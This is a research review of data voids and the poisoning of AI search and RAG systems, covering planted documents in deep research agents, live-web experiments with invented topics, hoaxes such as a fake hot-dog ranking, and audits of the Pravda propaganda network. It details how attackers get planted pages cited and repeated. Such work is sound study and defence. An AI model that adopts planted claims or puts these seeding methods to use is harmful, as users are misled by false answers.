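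Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, from a public database. For each, they used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and wrote 600 short contexts. Some contexts stated an answer plainly, some stated it emphatically and some denied it. The team asked six Pythia models about these facts using both open questions, such as what a country's capital is, and yes-or-no questions.

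In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, invented entities were significantly more susceptible than familiar ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question and 61 of 122 kinds of closed question. The gap generally grew with model size and was not significant in the smallest model. This would be expected if larger models store more information about real entities but still none about invented ones.

The other 49 kinds of open question and 61 kinds of closed question showed no significant difference in the expected direction. Du and colleagues suspect that the model didn't know some of the real entities well. They also counted how often each entity appeared near its correct answer in the training data. More frequent pairs had lower susceptibility, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Few of the frequently mentioned entities had very high scores, while scores for rarely mentioned ones ranged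 from low to high. Answers about obscure entities therefore seem easier to change in some cases, but not all.

### False passages against facts the model knows

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested whether retrieved text can override a correct answer the model would otherwise have given. GPT-4o first answered 100 questions about common misconceptions and general facts from memory, and got 74 right. It then answered each one again after reading three passages, with instructions to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted.

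GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer on 28 of the 74 questions even when all three passages came from Wikipedia and none was deliberately false. An automatic search had selected those passages, and some may have been incomplete or irrelevant. The number rose to 31 with one false passage, 34 with two and 42 with three. One false passage therefore led to only three more abandoned answers than the Wikipedia passages did, and three false passages led to 14 more.

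Llama-3.1-8B knew fewer of the answers at the outset and abandoned more of those it knew. Its rate rose from 42 per cent with no false passages to 48 per cent with one and 58 per cent with two. Knowing a fact helped a model resist false passages but didn't guarantee that it would keep the right answer. In one example, a model first put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, then changed its answer to 97 billion after two of its three passages gave the wrong figure.

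In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in deep research agents, which plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. They assigned a false conclusion to each of 100 research tasks, generated documents to support it, and inserted the documents into the search results of two open-source agents. They ran each agent with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro in turn.

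In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, no report adopted the false conclusion when no document was planted, but an average of 54.7 per cent did when there was one. More documents added little, with averages of 61.0 per cent for three and 58.3 per cent for five. Google's Gemini Deep Research was an exception, rising from 27 per cent with one document to 54 per cent with three. The researchers counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion as their own, a stricter standard than searching for the planted words.

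The flat result for the open-source agents fits the idea that repeated pages count for less than independent ones. It also fits a simpler explanation, that one document was enough because nothing in the search results contradicted the claim. Some of the false conclusions contradicted authoritative evidence, but others relied on an entity, event or research result that didn't exist. Honest sources rarely deny the existence of a study that nobody has heard of, so even a research task on a well-covered subject can contain a data void like the one around the obscure rumours about Ukrainian officials.

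A document's appearance considerably changed its influence. Documents written like research papers led to adoption in 61.0 per cent of the open-source agents' reports, against 37.5 per cent for those written like social media posts. Gemini was much more sensitive to the claimed standing of the institution behind a document, and its adoption rate fell from 54 per cent for high-authority institutions to 8 per cent for low-authority ones. The attacker had invented these signs of authority too, so relying on them protects a system only from attackers who don't fake them.

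Timing mattered even more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when the documents entered before the research began, and in 85.5 per cent when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. Later searches apparently gave the agents some chance to replace or challenge the false material.

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with web search to check each document, and kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The five included all three models that ran the agents. So a model could identify a document as misleading when checking it was the only task, and still adopt its conclusion during longer research.

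### From a fixed collection to the web

In all these experiments, the planted text was already in the collection or the search results, or the researchers gave it to the system directly. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini the false documents as local files while leaving its web search on. The success rates therefore apply only after an attacker has got a page indexed and past the spam filters. The chance of that may be small on the web, so a 97 per cent success rate in an experiment could correspond to a very low one in practice.

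The collections are also small compared with the web, with fewer than nine million texts in even the largest, and the retrievers in the benchmark rank texts by similarity alone. Search engines also use other signals, such as links, but these do little to protect a topic with almost no pages. The laboratory results therefore probably carry over best to names like Ulvexa, though only tests on live search can settle this.

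Most of the attackers in these studies also knew the exact question in advance. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues simulated conversations in which the system rewrote each question before searching, the attacks became less effective because the planted texts no longer matched the wording as closely. Chatbots that rewrite queries may get some of the same protection, but it should be weaker for questions about an invented product, since any sensible rewriting has to keep the product's name.

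Real pages are longer than the passages in these tests, and most RAG systems split documents into chunks before indexing them. According to *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, chunk size and overlap can concentrate, dilute or repeat a planted claim. One planted page could therefore take up several of the *k* places, or a claim near the end of a long page could end up in a chunk without the product name that made it easy to find.

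FLARE, one of the designs in the benchmark, first has the model answer from memory and searches only if the model assigns that answer a low probability. It resisted the attacks well because it often skipped the search and so never retrieved the planted text. This helps with questions the model can answer confidently, such as the capital of France, but FLARE would usually search the web for a question about the history of a village.

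## Live-web experiments with made-up topics and single planted pages

On the live web, a search engine has to index a planted page before a chatbot can retrieve and use it. Several teams have tested this sequence by publishing pages about things that don't exist and then questioning commercial chatbots. Made-up topics limit the harm to anyone who stumbles on a page and make results easy to trace, since an invented name in an answer almost certainly came from the planted page. But a made-up topic starts with no honest sources, so most of these experiments cannot measure how much protection honest sources give.

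### Fifty-six empty topics

Guerra and colleagues began with 90 invented claims and discarded any that might cause harm or that did not create a real data void, which left 56. The claims concerned business, health, law, politics and technology, and covered all five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd described. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another was about "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places without sensors or automated decisions.

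ChatGPT wrote a single web page for each claim, and two of the researchers checked it. Each page contained several invented names or figures as markers, which would reveal the page's influence if they appeared in an answer. The page on red aircraft, for example, described an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" by a Professor Benji Nato.

On the 25th day after publication, the researchers recorded 504 answers from ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They asked each system about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. They counted an answer as a success if it cited the page in its text (144 answers), repeated the page's invented details without a link (five) or only listed the page among its sources (seven). These 156 successes made up 31 per cent of the answers.

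The result depended heavily on the topic. Fifteen of the pages were on sites that search engines were unlikely to find, and none of them appeared. Of the other 41 pages, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine answers, but only one appeared in all nine. Chance also played a part, because 14 to 18 per cent of topics changed status on each chatbot between the last two daily runs.

### The site mattered more than the page

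The researchers used three kinds of site: an established site that was more than six years old and had links from other websites, new sites whose pages they submitted to Google, and new sites whose pages they left search engines to discover. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Site | Topics | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 20 | 78 | 38 | 52 | 56 |
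| New, submitted to Google | 21 | 14 | 43 | 30 | 29 |
| New, not submitted | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the sites in the last row raises the overall success rate to 42.3 per cent. The chance that a chatbot would find and read an unsubmitted page within 25 days was apparently close to zero, so even answers on an empty topic were not easy to influence.

Guerra and colleagues found no significant effect of the choice of chatbot in a regression that included all the factors. In their table, however, Gemini used the planted pages about twice as often as ChatGPT on the established site but only a third as often on the new sites. Both chatbots answered questions on the same topics, so differences between topics can't explain this reversal. The regression estimated one effect for the site and another for the chatbot, so it could not detect that a site's value depends on which chatbot someone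 asks.

A page's wording had little effect. Forty-six pages had all five features, such as statistics and technical terms, that the researchers had selected in their earlier study of ChatGPT's citations, and ten pages had none. Pages with the features did slightly worse, but the difference was well within chance, and a further test ruled out that the features doubled or halved the odds. The cost model would predict this for an empty topic, where a page has hardly any competitors to outweigh.

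### Which voids were easiest to fill

The paper's results for individual topics give the following success rates for each kind of void.

| Kind of void | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 44 of 90 | 49% |
| Strategic new terms | 33 of 99 | 33% |
| Outdated terms | 31 of 108 | 29% |
| Fragmented concepts | 29 of 108 | 27% |
| Problematic queries | 19 of 99 | 19% |

If honest pages protect an answer, new terms should be easier to exploit than outdated terms or fragmented concepts, whose meanings existing pages already cover. The success rates follow that order, but the differences could be due to chance. After adjustment for the site and the other factors, only two kinds of void clearly differed from the average. The odds of success were 3.57 times the average for breaking news and 0.29 times for problematic queries.

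Invented claims about breaking news did best, even though reporters had written plenty about events such as the CES technology show. None of that coverage dealt with the invented claim, so no honest page contradicted it. The result is weak evidence about the first hours of a news event, because the researchers recorded the answers more than three weeks after publishing the pages. They suggest that a recent date and a real event may have helped, but they did not test this.

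A chatbot may be more cautious with a problematic query because of its loaded premise. The page claiming that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas was on the established site, but it appeared in none of the nine answers about that claim. Existing articles about other 5G conspiracy theories may have crowded it out, or the model may have recognised the type of question.

One invented claim was about the Epstein case, a heavily covered subject, and its page appeared in one of nine answers. A page on a similar new site about an invented fungus-based plastic, tied to a meeting of the International Renewable Energy Agency, also appeared in one of nine. The single Epstein example can't establish whether heavy coverage of a subject helps keep planted pages out of answers.

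After the regression accounted for all six factors, about 37 per cent of the remaining variation came from differences between individual topics. The number of competing pages may be one of those differences, but Guerra and colleagues did not measure it.

The tone of the question made little difference. The planted page appeared in 34 per cent of answers to excited questions, 31 per cent for neutral ones and 28 per cent for sceptical ones, a trend that was not statistically significant. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question, the rate rose from 31 to 39 per cent. So someone who persuades people to look up a claim may make the planted page more likely to appear by giving them more of its phrases to use in their questions.

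The researchers acknowledge that the trial has no comparison group of well-documented topics. On a well-documented topic, the same pages might have succeeded in 20 per cent of answers, or in almost none. The trial used only one page per topic, so its success rate is probably lower than a coordinated campaign's.

### The sites AI search services cite

Liu and colleagues came closer to making the missing comparison by including a subject that people had already discussed at length. Before publishing anything, they mapped the sources that ten AI search services cited in answers to 120 ordinary questions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

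A few sites received many of the citations. Each service's 20 most cited sites received 20.5 per cent of the citations from DeepSeek and 70.8 per cent of those from Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu. Sites that Baidu owns received 24.4 per cent of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share from the other services. Two services' top-20 lists typically had only about seven sites in common.

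Often-cited sites can be fairly easy to publish on. On average, ordinary users could post on eight of each service's ten most cited sites. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 such platforms, and rated the barriers to both steps as low or medium on 15 of them. An attacker may not need an old domain if posts from new accounts benefit from a popular platform's standing.

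### An invented concept, an invented product and an old argument

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles across nine platforms, with one article on each of three topics per platform. Two of the topics were invented. One was a concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced bubble formation in fuel tanks in near-weightlessness, and the other was a product, a split keyboard. The third topic was a real and much-discussed question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and the articles on it included an invented statistic.

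The researchers then asked the ten services about each topic every day for a week. Eight services cited the concept articles, three the product articles and three the opinion articles. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5 per cent cited one of the articles and 7.5 per cent contained a marker.

The published rates for each topic count a service's answers only from the day it first cited one of the articles on that topic, so they leave out services that never did. The table gives the percentage of answers with a citation, followed by the percentage with a marker, for all the citing services together and for the four that cited articles on more than one topic.

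| Service | Invented concept | Invented product | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citing services | 62.9 / 32.2 | 36.4 / 4.7 | 18.8 / 3.5 |
| Wenxin | 64.0 / 48.0 | 13.3 / 13.3 | 13.3 / 6.7 |
| Doubao | 85.7 / 65.7 | 25.7 / 2.9 | never cited |
| Perplexity | 37.1 / 0 | never cited | 11.4 / 0 |
| Qwen | never cited | 57.1 / 2.9 | 28.6 / 5.7 |

The first row looks like good evidence that existing discussion protects an answer from steering. The gap is even larger over the full week, when the services cited the concept articles 129 times, the product articles 31 times and the opinion articles 16 times. If each topic received about a third of the 1,004 answers, the citation rates were roughly 39, 9 and 5 per cent.

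But the topics differ in more than the amount of earlier discussion. The questions about the concept covered what it was, how people used it and how it compared with alternatives. The keyboard questions were about whether to buy it, and the questions about programmers called for a judgement. A question about buying a keyboard can lead a service to consult reviews of real keyboards, even though nobody else has written about the invented one. The type of question therefore changed along with the amount of competing material, and with only one topic of each type, no analysis can separate their effects.

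The combined rates also combine services that behaved differently. Wenxin, the only one to cite all three topics, cited the concept far more often than the product or the opinion. Doubao and Perplexity also favoured the concept over the one other topic they cited. Qwen cited the product and opinion articles but never the concept. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate a single cause.

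The services treated the two invented topics very differently, although both had almost no prior coverage. A question about a name that nobody has used before can still bring in competing pages about similar things. The established topic was harder to influence, but three services still cited new articles on a debate that already had many participants.

### Ten more invented topics

To check that the Cactus Gravity Protocol was not a lucky choice, the researchers invented ten more subjects, including a snack shop, a television show and a bookstore. They published three posts about each and asked the ten services about these subjects for a week. Nine of the ten subjects appeared in at least one answer. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 per cent cited a post and 28.8 per cent contained a marker. These rates include answers from before a service's first citation, so the comparable figure from the earlier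 test is 17.5 per cent.

The one failure involved an aroma storage box. The services apparently misread or rewrote its name, and then retrieved unrelated pages. An invented name thus helps an attacker only if the search system preserves it.

Success rates for the other nine ranged from 22.4 per cent of answers for a smart-home device to 58.1 per cent for a photography project. The three consumer products had an average citation rate of 15 per cent, or 23 per cent without the failed storage box, while the other seven subjects averaged 40 per cent. All ten were new to the web, so the gap again suggests that product questions draw more competition or that services handle them differently, though three products are too few to establish a rule.

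DeepSeek cited none of the ten, and it had cited none of the earlier articles either. Its citations were also the least concentrated in the map, with only a fifth going to the top 20 sites. The chosen platforms may therefore have had less chance of reaching its answers, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Better sites, more posts and deleted pages

In the matched test of often-cited and rarely cited platforms, the two articles in each pair made conflicting claims about a real but obscure destination, for example that it was good value or that it was polluted. This brought the test closer than the others to a contest between sources. But it recorded only which article appeared first in any service's answers. It did not show which description the answers favoured, or whether an article would have kept its position if more pages had contradicted it.

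When Liu and colleagues varied the number of articles on a single platform, much of the gain in citations came early. The topic with two articles had 61 citations, almost half as many as the topic with 20. Grok cited the articles more often with each increase, Wenxin and Doubao peaked at 15 articles, and ChatGPT and Qwen cited none at any level. Because the topics differed, a more memorable name could account for part of the early gain.

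The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after 11 days and kept querying the services for another four days. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol on the last day, and several other services occasionally cited deleted pages. The opinion citations disappeared on the first day after deletion. The researchers suspect the services were using cached copies or outdated indexes.

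Deletion may help less on a sparsely documented topic because the service has no other page to use instead. The citations to the opinion articles disappeared quickly, which is consistent with this, but the services had rarely cited those articles to begin with. Four days is also too short to tell how long a deleted page can influence answers.

### Fictional people and rare species

In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of obscure subject on ChatGPT and Perplexity: fictional people, such as an architect named Caelis Novarre, and real but little-known species, such as the Amami tip-nosed frog. The researchers wrote and published the original pages about the fictional people. They then prepared five questions about each person or species and checked that both systems could answer them correctly.

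Next they published versions of the source pages with the facts negated or scrambled. Novarre's original page called him a pioneer of the "Vertical Oasis Initiative", while the altered one said he had obstructed it. The table shows how often each system retrieved an altered page and how its accuracy changed.

| Subject | System | Altered page retrieved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
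| Fictional people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Fictional people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

Accuracy on the fictional people fell by 95 percentage points in ChatGPT and 65 in Perplexity, compared with 15 points in both systems for the rare species. Unlike in the trial with 56 empty topics, the planted pages here had to compete with at least one page that gave the original facts, but this evidently offered little protection. Prompting the systems to compare sources and favour reliable ones did not help much either.

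Much of the difference arose in retrieval, because the systems retrieved altered pages far less often for the species than for the fictional people. If every new error came from an altered page, then ChatGPT, when it retrieved such a page, gave wrong answers to 96 per cent of questions about fictional people and 75 per cent of those about species. The figures for Perplexity are 66 and 38 per cent. Existing coverage appears to have protected the species in the two ways expected from the cost model, by keeping planted pages out of the results and by outweighing some of those that got in.

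This is probably the most direct live-web evidence that slightly better documentation makes an answer harder to change, but it is weak. The accuracy figures move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 questions per group, so a 15-point fall may be only three answers. The groups also differ in ways other than their number of pages. A frog may have an entry on an established reference site, and a model may have learned about it in training, but neither is true of a person the researchers have just invented.

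An attack can also lower accuracy without fully steering the answer. When asked about the frog's snout after the attack, Perplexity replied that some sources described it as pointed and others as blunt. Choi and colleagues present this as an example of a manipulated answer, and it is less useful than the original. But it does not simply give the attacker's version, and a reader would at least learn that the sources disagree.

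### A hot-dog champion and a card-game champion

Two demonstrations from 2026 show how little effort it can take to steer AI answers on a topic with little or no other coverage. In February, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He had also published a page about imaginary traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping. When the host searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers.

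Germain's success was not universal or permanent. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. When Gizmodo repeated the test, Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, then, after further questions, linked to Germain's post and called the story misleading or humorous.

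Gizmodo took this to mean that the companies had updated their systems. Another possibility is that the topic no longer had little written about it, because the BBC and others had published articles explaining the hoax. Google's results for "miserable failure" had changed in a similar way once journalists wrote about that prank. A false claim that attracts no attention may never prompt such an article.

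Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later tried to take the title with her own page about a newer contest. The AI system she targeted still named Germain. He suspects the BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his position, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. If he is right, a correction can add to the material linking a name to a claim. But this was one attempt, and other differences between the two pages could explain the result.

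In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes a hoax about the card game 6 Nimmt!, which had no world championship as far as he knew. He registered a website for about $12, published a press release there announcing that he had won the world championship, and added the claim to the game's Wikipedia article, citing his own site. Several chatbots then named him as the champion. By his estimate, the web had perhaps ten meaningful sources on the question, and none of them contradicted him.

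The Wikipedia edit and the press release both came from Stoner, though they seemed to confirm each other. The correction for repeated evidence treats such pages as perfectly correlated, so they count as a single source however many there are. The Wikipedia edit had been up since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes after he published his account online. Presumably very few people had read about the championship before then, and none of them had removed the edit.

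Germain and Stoner both chose questions on which they expected to succeed, and neither ran a control by trying the same method on a well-documented subject. Failed hoaxes also rarely make the news, though Notopoulos's did. These cases prove that one person can change an answer with little effort, but not how often the method works or how much the shortage of sources contributed.

A third case suggests that cheap manipulation can also work on topics that already have coverage. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes an author who paid about $80 for a press release that called their new book on search optimization "bestselling". Hundreds of news sites carried it, and Google's AI Overview then recommended the book to someone searching for bestselling books on the subject. The press release may have succeeded against competing books because few of their publishers make the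 claim in those words, or because of the standing of the sites that carried it.

The companies replied in general terms. Germain says that Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. A Google spokesperson told Phan Nay that the company had "robust protections against common forms of manipulation". Stoner reports no reply from any AI company. Liu and colleagues sent their findings to all ten services, and six acknowledged the findings and said they would take them into account.

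AI Overviews could be 99 per cent spam-free overall and still have a serious problem on rare questions. Suppose 2 per cent of answers concern sparsely documented topics and spam affects 40 per cent of those. If all other answers were clean, the overall rate would still be 99.2 per cent spam-free. The example is invented, but it shows why a single average is not enough to answer the question Germain's page raised.

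### Cited, repeated and believed

A citation proves that a service found a page, but the answer may not rely on the page or agree with it. Counting citations would treat ChatGPT's link to Germain's post as a success for the hoax, even though ChatGPT called the story misleading. In the trial by Guerra and colleagues, 144 of the 156 successes were citations, and about a quarter of the answers that cited or used a planted page also cast doubt on it.

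A marker shows that the model took something specific from the page. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, Perplexity cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao cited the keyboard articles in nine of 35 answers and repeated a marker in one. The ten later topics had nearly as many answers with markers as with citations, so AI search does not always produce this gap. Marker counts can understate a page's influence when an answer adopts its general claim without the invented statistic, and overstate it when an answer quotes the statistic in order to question it.

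Determining whether the system endorses a claim requires judging the whole answer. The test by Choi and colleagues comes closest to this because it checked answers against known facts, but it could not distinguish confusion from acceptance. Dahal and Xiong's stricter check for endorsement showed in the laboratory that the difference can be large.

None of these experiments measured whether readers believed the answers. The seller of Ulvexa profits only if the parent trusts the answer enough to buy the supplement. A parent who sees a citation may open it, notice that the page belongs to the seller and decide not to buy, or may never look beyond the chatbot's reply.

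## Audits of deployed chatbots for propaganda and scams

The live-web experiments used a claim that the researchers had made up, whereas audits test deployed chatbots on false claims that are already circulating. Auditors ask the chatbots set questions about these claims, then try to trace any false answers to their sources. Audits therefore come closer to what a user might encounter, but auditors don't control what is on the web. They rarely know how many honest pages address a claim, how many pages were planted, or whether the model learned about the claim in training. If chatbots do worse on one group of claims than on another, a shortage of honest pages is only one possible reason.

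### The Pravda network

The best-known audit concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracted very few readers, with one of its English-language sites averaging 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studied the network, concluded that it was probably meant to influence AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

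NewsGuard's analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was written as if by a user trying to produce false content, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 34 per cent repeated the claim, 48 per cent debunked it and 18 per cent did neither. When the analysts asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. There had been no ban, because the app had never been available in Ukraine.

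Four days after publishing the audit, NewsGuard (2025) launched FAILSafe, a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign influence operations. NewsGuard therefore had a commercial interest in the problem it was measuring.

### A second audit finds far fewer false answers

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

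| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims | 13 questions |
| Style of prompt | Neutral, leading and hostile | Neutral |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The audits differ much less on links to Pravda than on false answers. Different scoring rules probably explain part of the gap in false answers. NewsGuard counted an answer as false if it repeated a false claim, even with a caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

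The prompts differed too. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard's report but asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social instead of why he had. They also told the chatbots to start with "yes" or "no", explain the answer and list their sources, which may have made the chatbots more careful. By April, NewsGuard's report was also online, so a search for some of these claims could find a page debunking them.

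Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding scheme, and that it relied on obscure questions designed to evade safety filters. Their own audit used few questions, all in English, and none from a user who already believes the claim. They acknowledge most of these limits.

### What the Pravda links show about data voids

Alyukov and colleagues compared three groups of questions to find out when chatbots cite Pravda. The first group had three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. The second group, five questions from NewsGuard, produced 14 Pravda links in 160 answers. The third group had five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. It produced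 20 links in 160 answers. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when a question falls into a data void.

The cost model predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be from 416 independent answers, because a chatbot asked the same question eight times usually used much the same sources. For example, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers about whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. All 34 links came from five of the 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot, four involving Copilot and one involving Grok. Five pairings chosen at random from the 52 would include none of the three widely debunked claims about a quarter of the time.

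The obscure questions had few competing pages, but they also took their details from Pravda's articles and so matched the articles' wording. This match could explain some of the Pravda links, since shared wording also helped planted pages appear in the live-web trial by Guerra and colleagues.

Links to Pravda don't explain most of the false answers either. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. Those answers could have come from other unreliable pages, from training or from the model making something up. Of the 34 answers that did link to Pravda, only four used the link to support a false claim. Ten others presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, which could still leave a reader thinking the matter was open.

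### Flooding the web can fill a void

Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. That is a reasonable test of whether the network had changed a model's general outlook through training, but a poor test of whether it had placed pages where a search would find them, since such pages should do best on questions that few others have addressed. In the cost model, the network's planted pages and the lack of honest ones can both contribute to the same false answer.

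Sadeghi describes a story that Russian state media circulated after Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. According to the story, the attack killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's defence command said it had no F-16 instructor by that name. Before the story appeared, the name had been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Honest reporters covering the war had no reason to mention the supposed pilot, and chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story.

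Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network deliberately targets sparsely documented topics, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of whether Western media have covered the subject. But when a network publishes millions of articles, some will address questions that nobody else has answered, even if it didn't target them.

It is also unclear how much difference Pravda itself made. According to Sadeghi, by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated false Russian claims, linking to other propaganda sites instead. Neither audit ran the better test of comparing equally obscure claims, only some of which Pravda had republished.

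### Pravda pages in a training archive

These audits cannot separate what a model learned in training from what it found in a search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for evidence that propaganda enters models through training by searching Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training text. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These are a small share of the archive, which gathers about two billion pages in each monthly crawl, but the training experiments suggest that a small share may still be enough to influence a model.

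DFRLab also looked for propaganda in a finished model, Llama 3.1 405B, because developers filter what they take from the archive. Meta had trained the model on text up to December 2023, before most of Pravda's output existed. Given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. The archive held at least 17 copies of the article. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, even though the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages.

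A model that can complete an article from its first sentence won't necessarily assert the article's claims when someone asks a question. DFRLab showed that propaganda can get into a model's training data, but it didn't show that Pravda has changed what chatbots tell people.

DFRLab attributes the influence of articles like those on the laboratory story partly to a lack of non-Russian reporting on the subject, but Alyukov and colleagues put a question about the same laboratories among their well-covered claims. Neither team reported a count of the relevant pages, so their disagreement about whether the topic is sparsely documented rests on judgement, a weakness shared by all this work.

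### Chatbots compared with search engines

Search engines may be no better than chatbots at keeping propaganda from users. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard compared the two in July 2026 for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. They then put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

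The chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports complete failures in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7 per cent) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15 per cent). The remaining chatbot answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

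NPR judged chatbots and search engines by different standards. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the false claim uncritically, regardless of which links a user would have clicked. This standard was lenient toward search engines, so the chatbots' lower failure rate is impressive. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have accounted for more than its share of the failures.

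The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. They debunked most claims overall, but the three products differed greatly. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the claim. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR did not test why the summaries failed more often, but they may have less chance than a chatbot to search again or weigh sources.

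NPR found that chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely the same rates as search results did. Their advantage over search seems to come less from finding better pages than from how they use them. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, which readers of a list of links would have to work out themselves. Counting citations alone can therefore make chatbots look much worse. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts.

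Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The second objection is fair for estimating how often an ordinary user sees propaganda, but not for studying how chatbots handle rare questions. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft, but that does not help with other obscure claims.

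### Before and after a fact-check

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* provides the audit evidence that bears most directly on honest sources. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected a fabrication 93 per cent of the time if at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76 per cent of the time if none had.

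Models repeated the fabricated claims outright in 3 per cent of the 2,268 responses. In another 16 per cent, they hedged, so a user could not have told whether the claim was true. The propagandist therefore succeeded less completely than the experiments with invented topics might suggest.

The 17-point gap can't all be attributed to the fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already spreading, which journalists are likely to have covered too, so a debunked claim may have several honest sources while an unchecked one has none. But the researchers found that models used the particular vocabulary of corrections published before the models' training ended, which suggests that some of the effect comes from the corrections themselves. They describe this analysis as exploratory.

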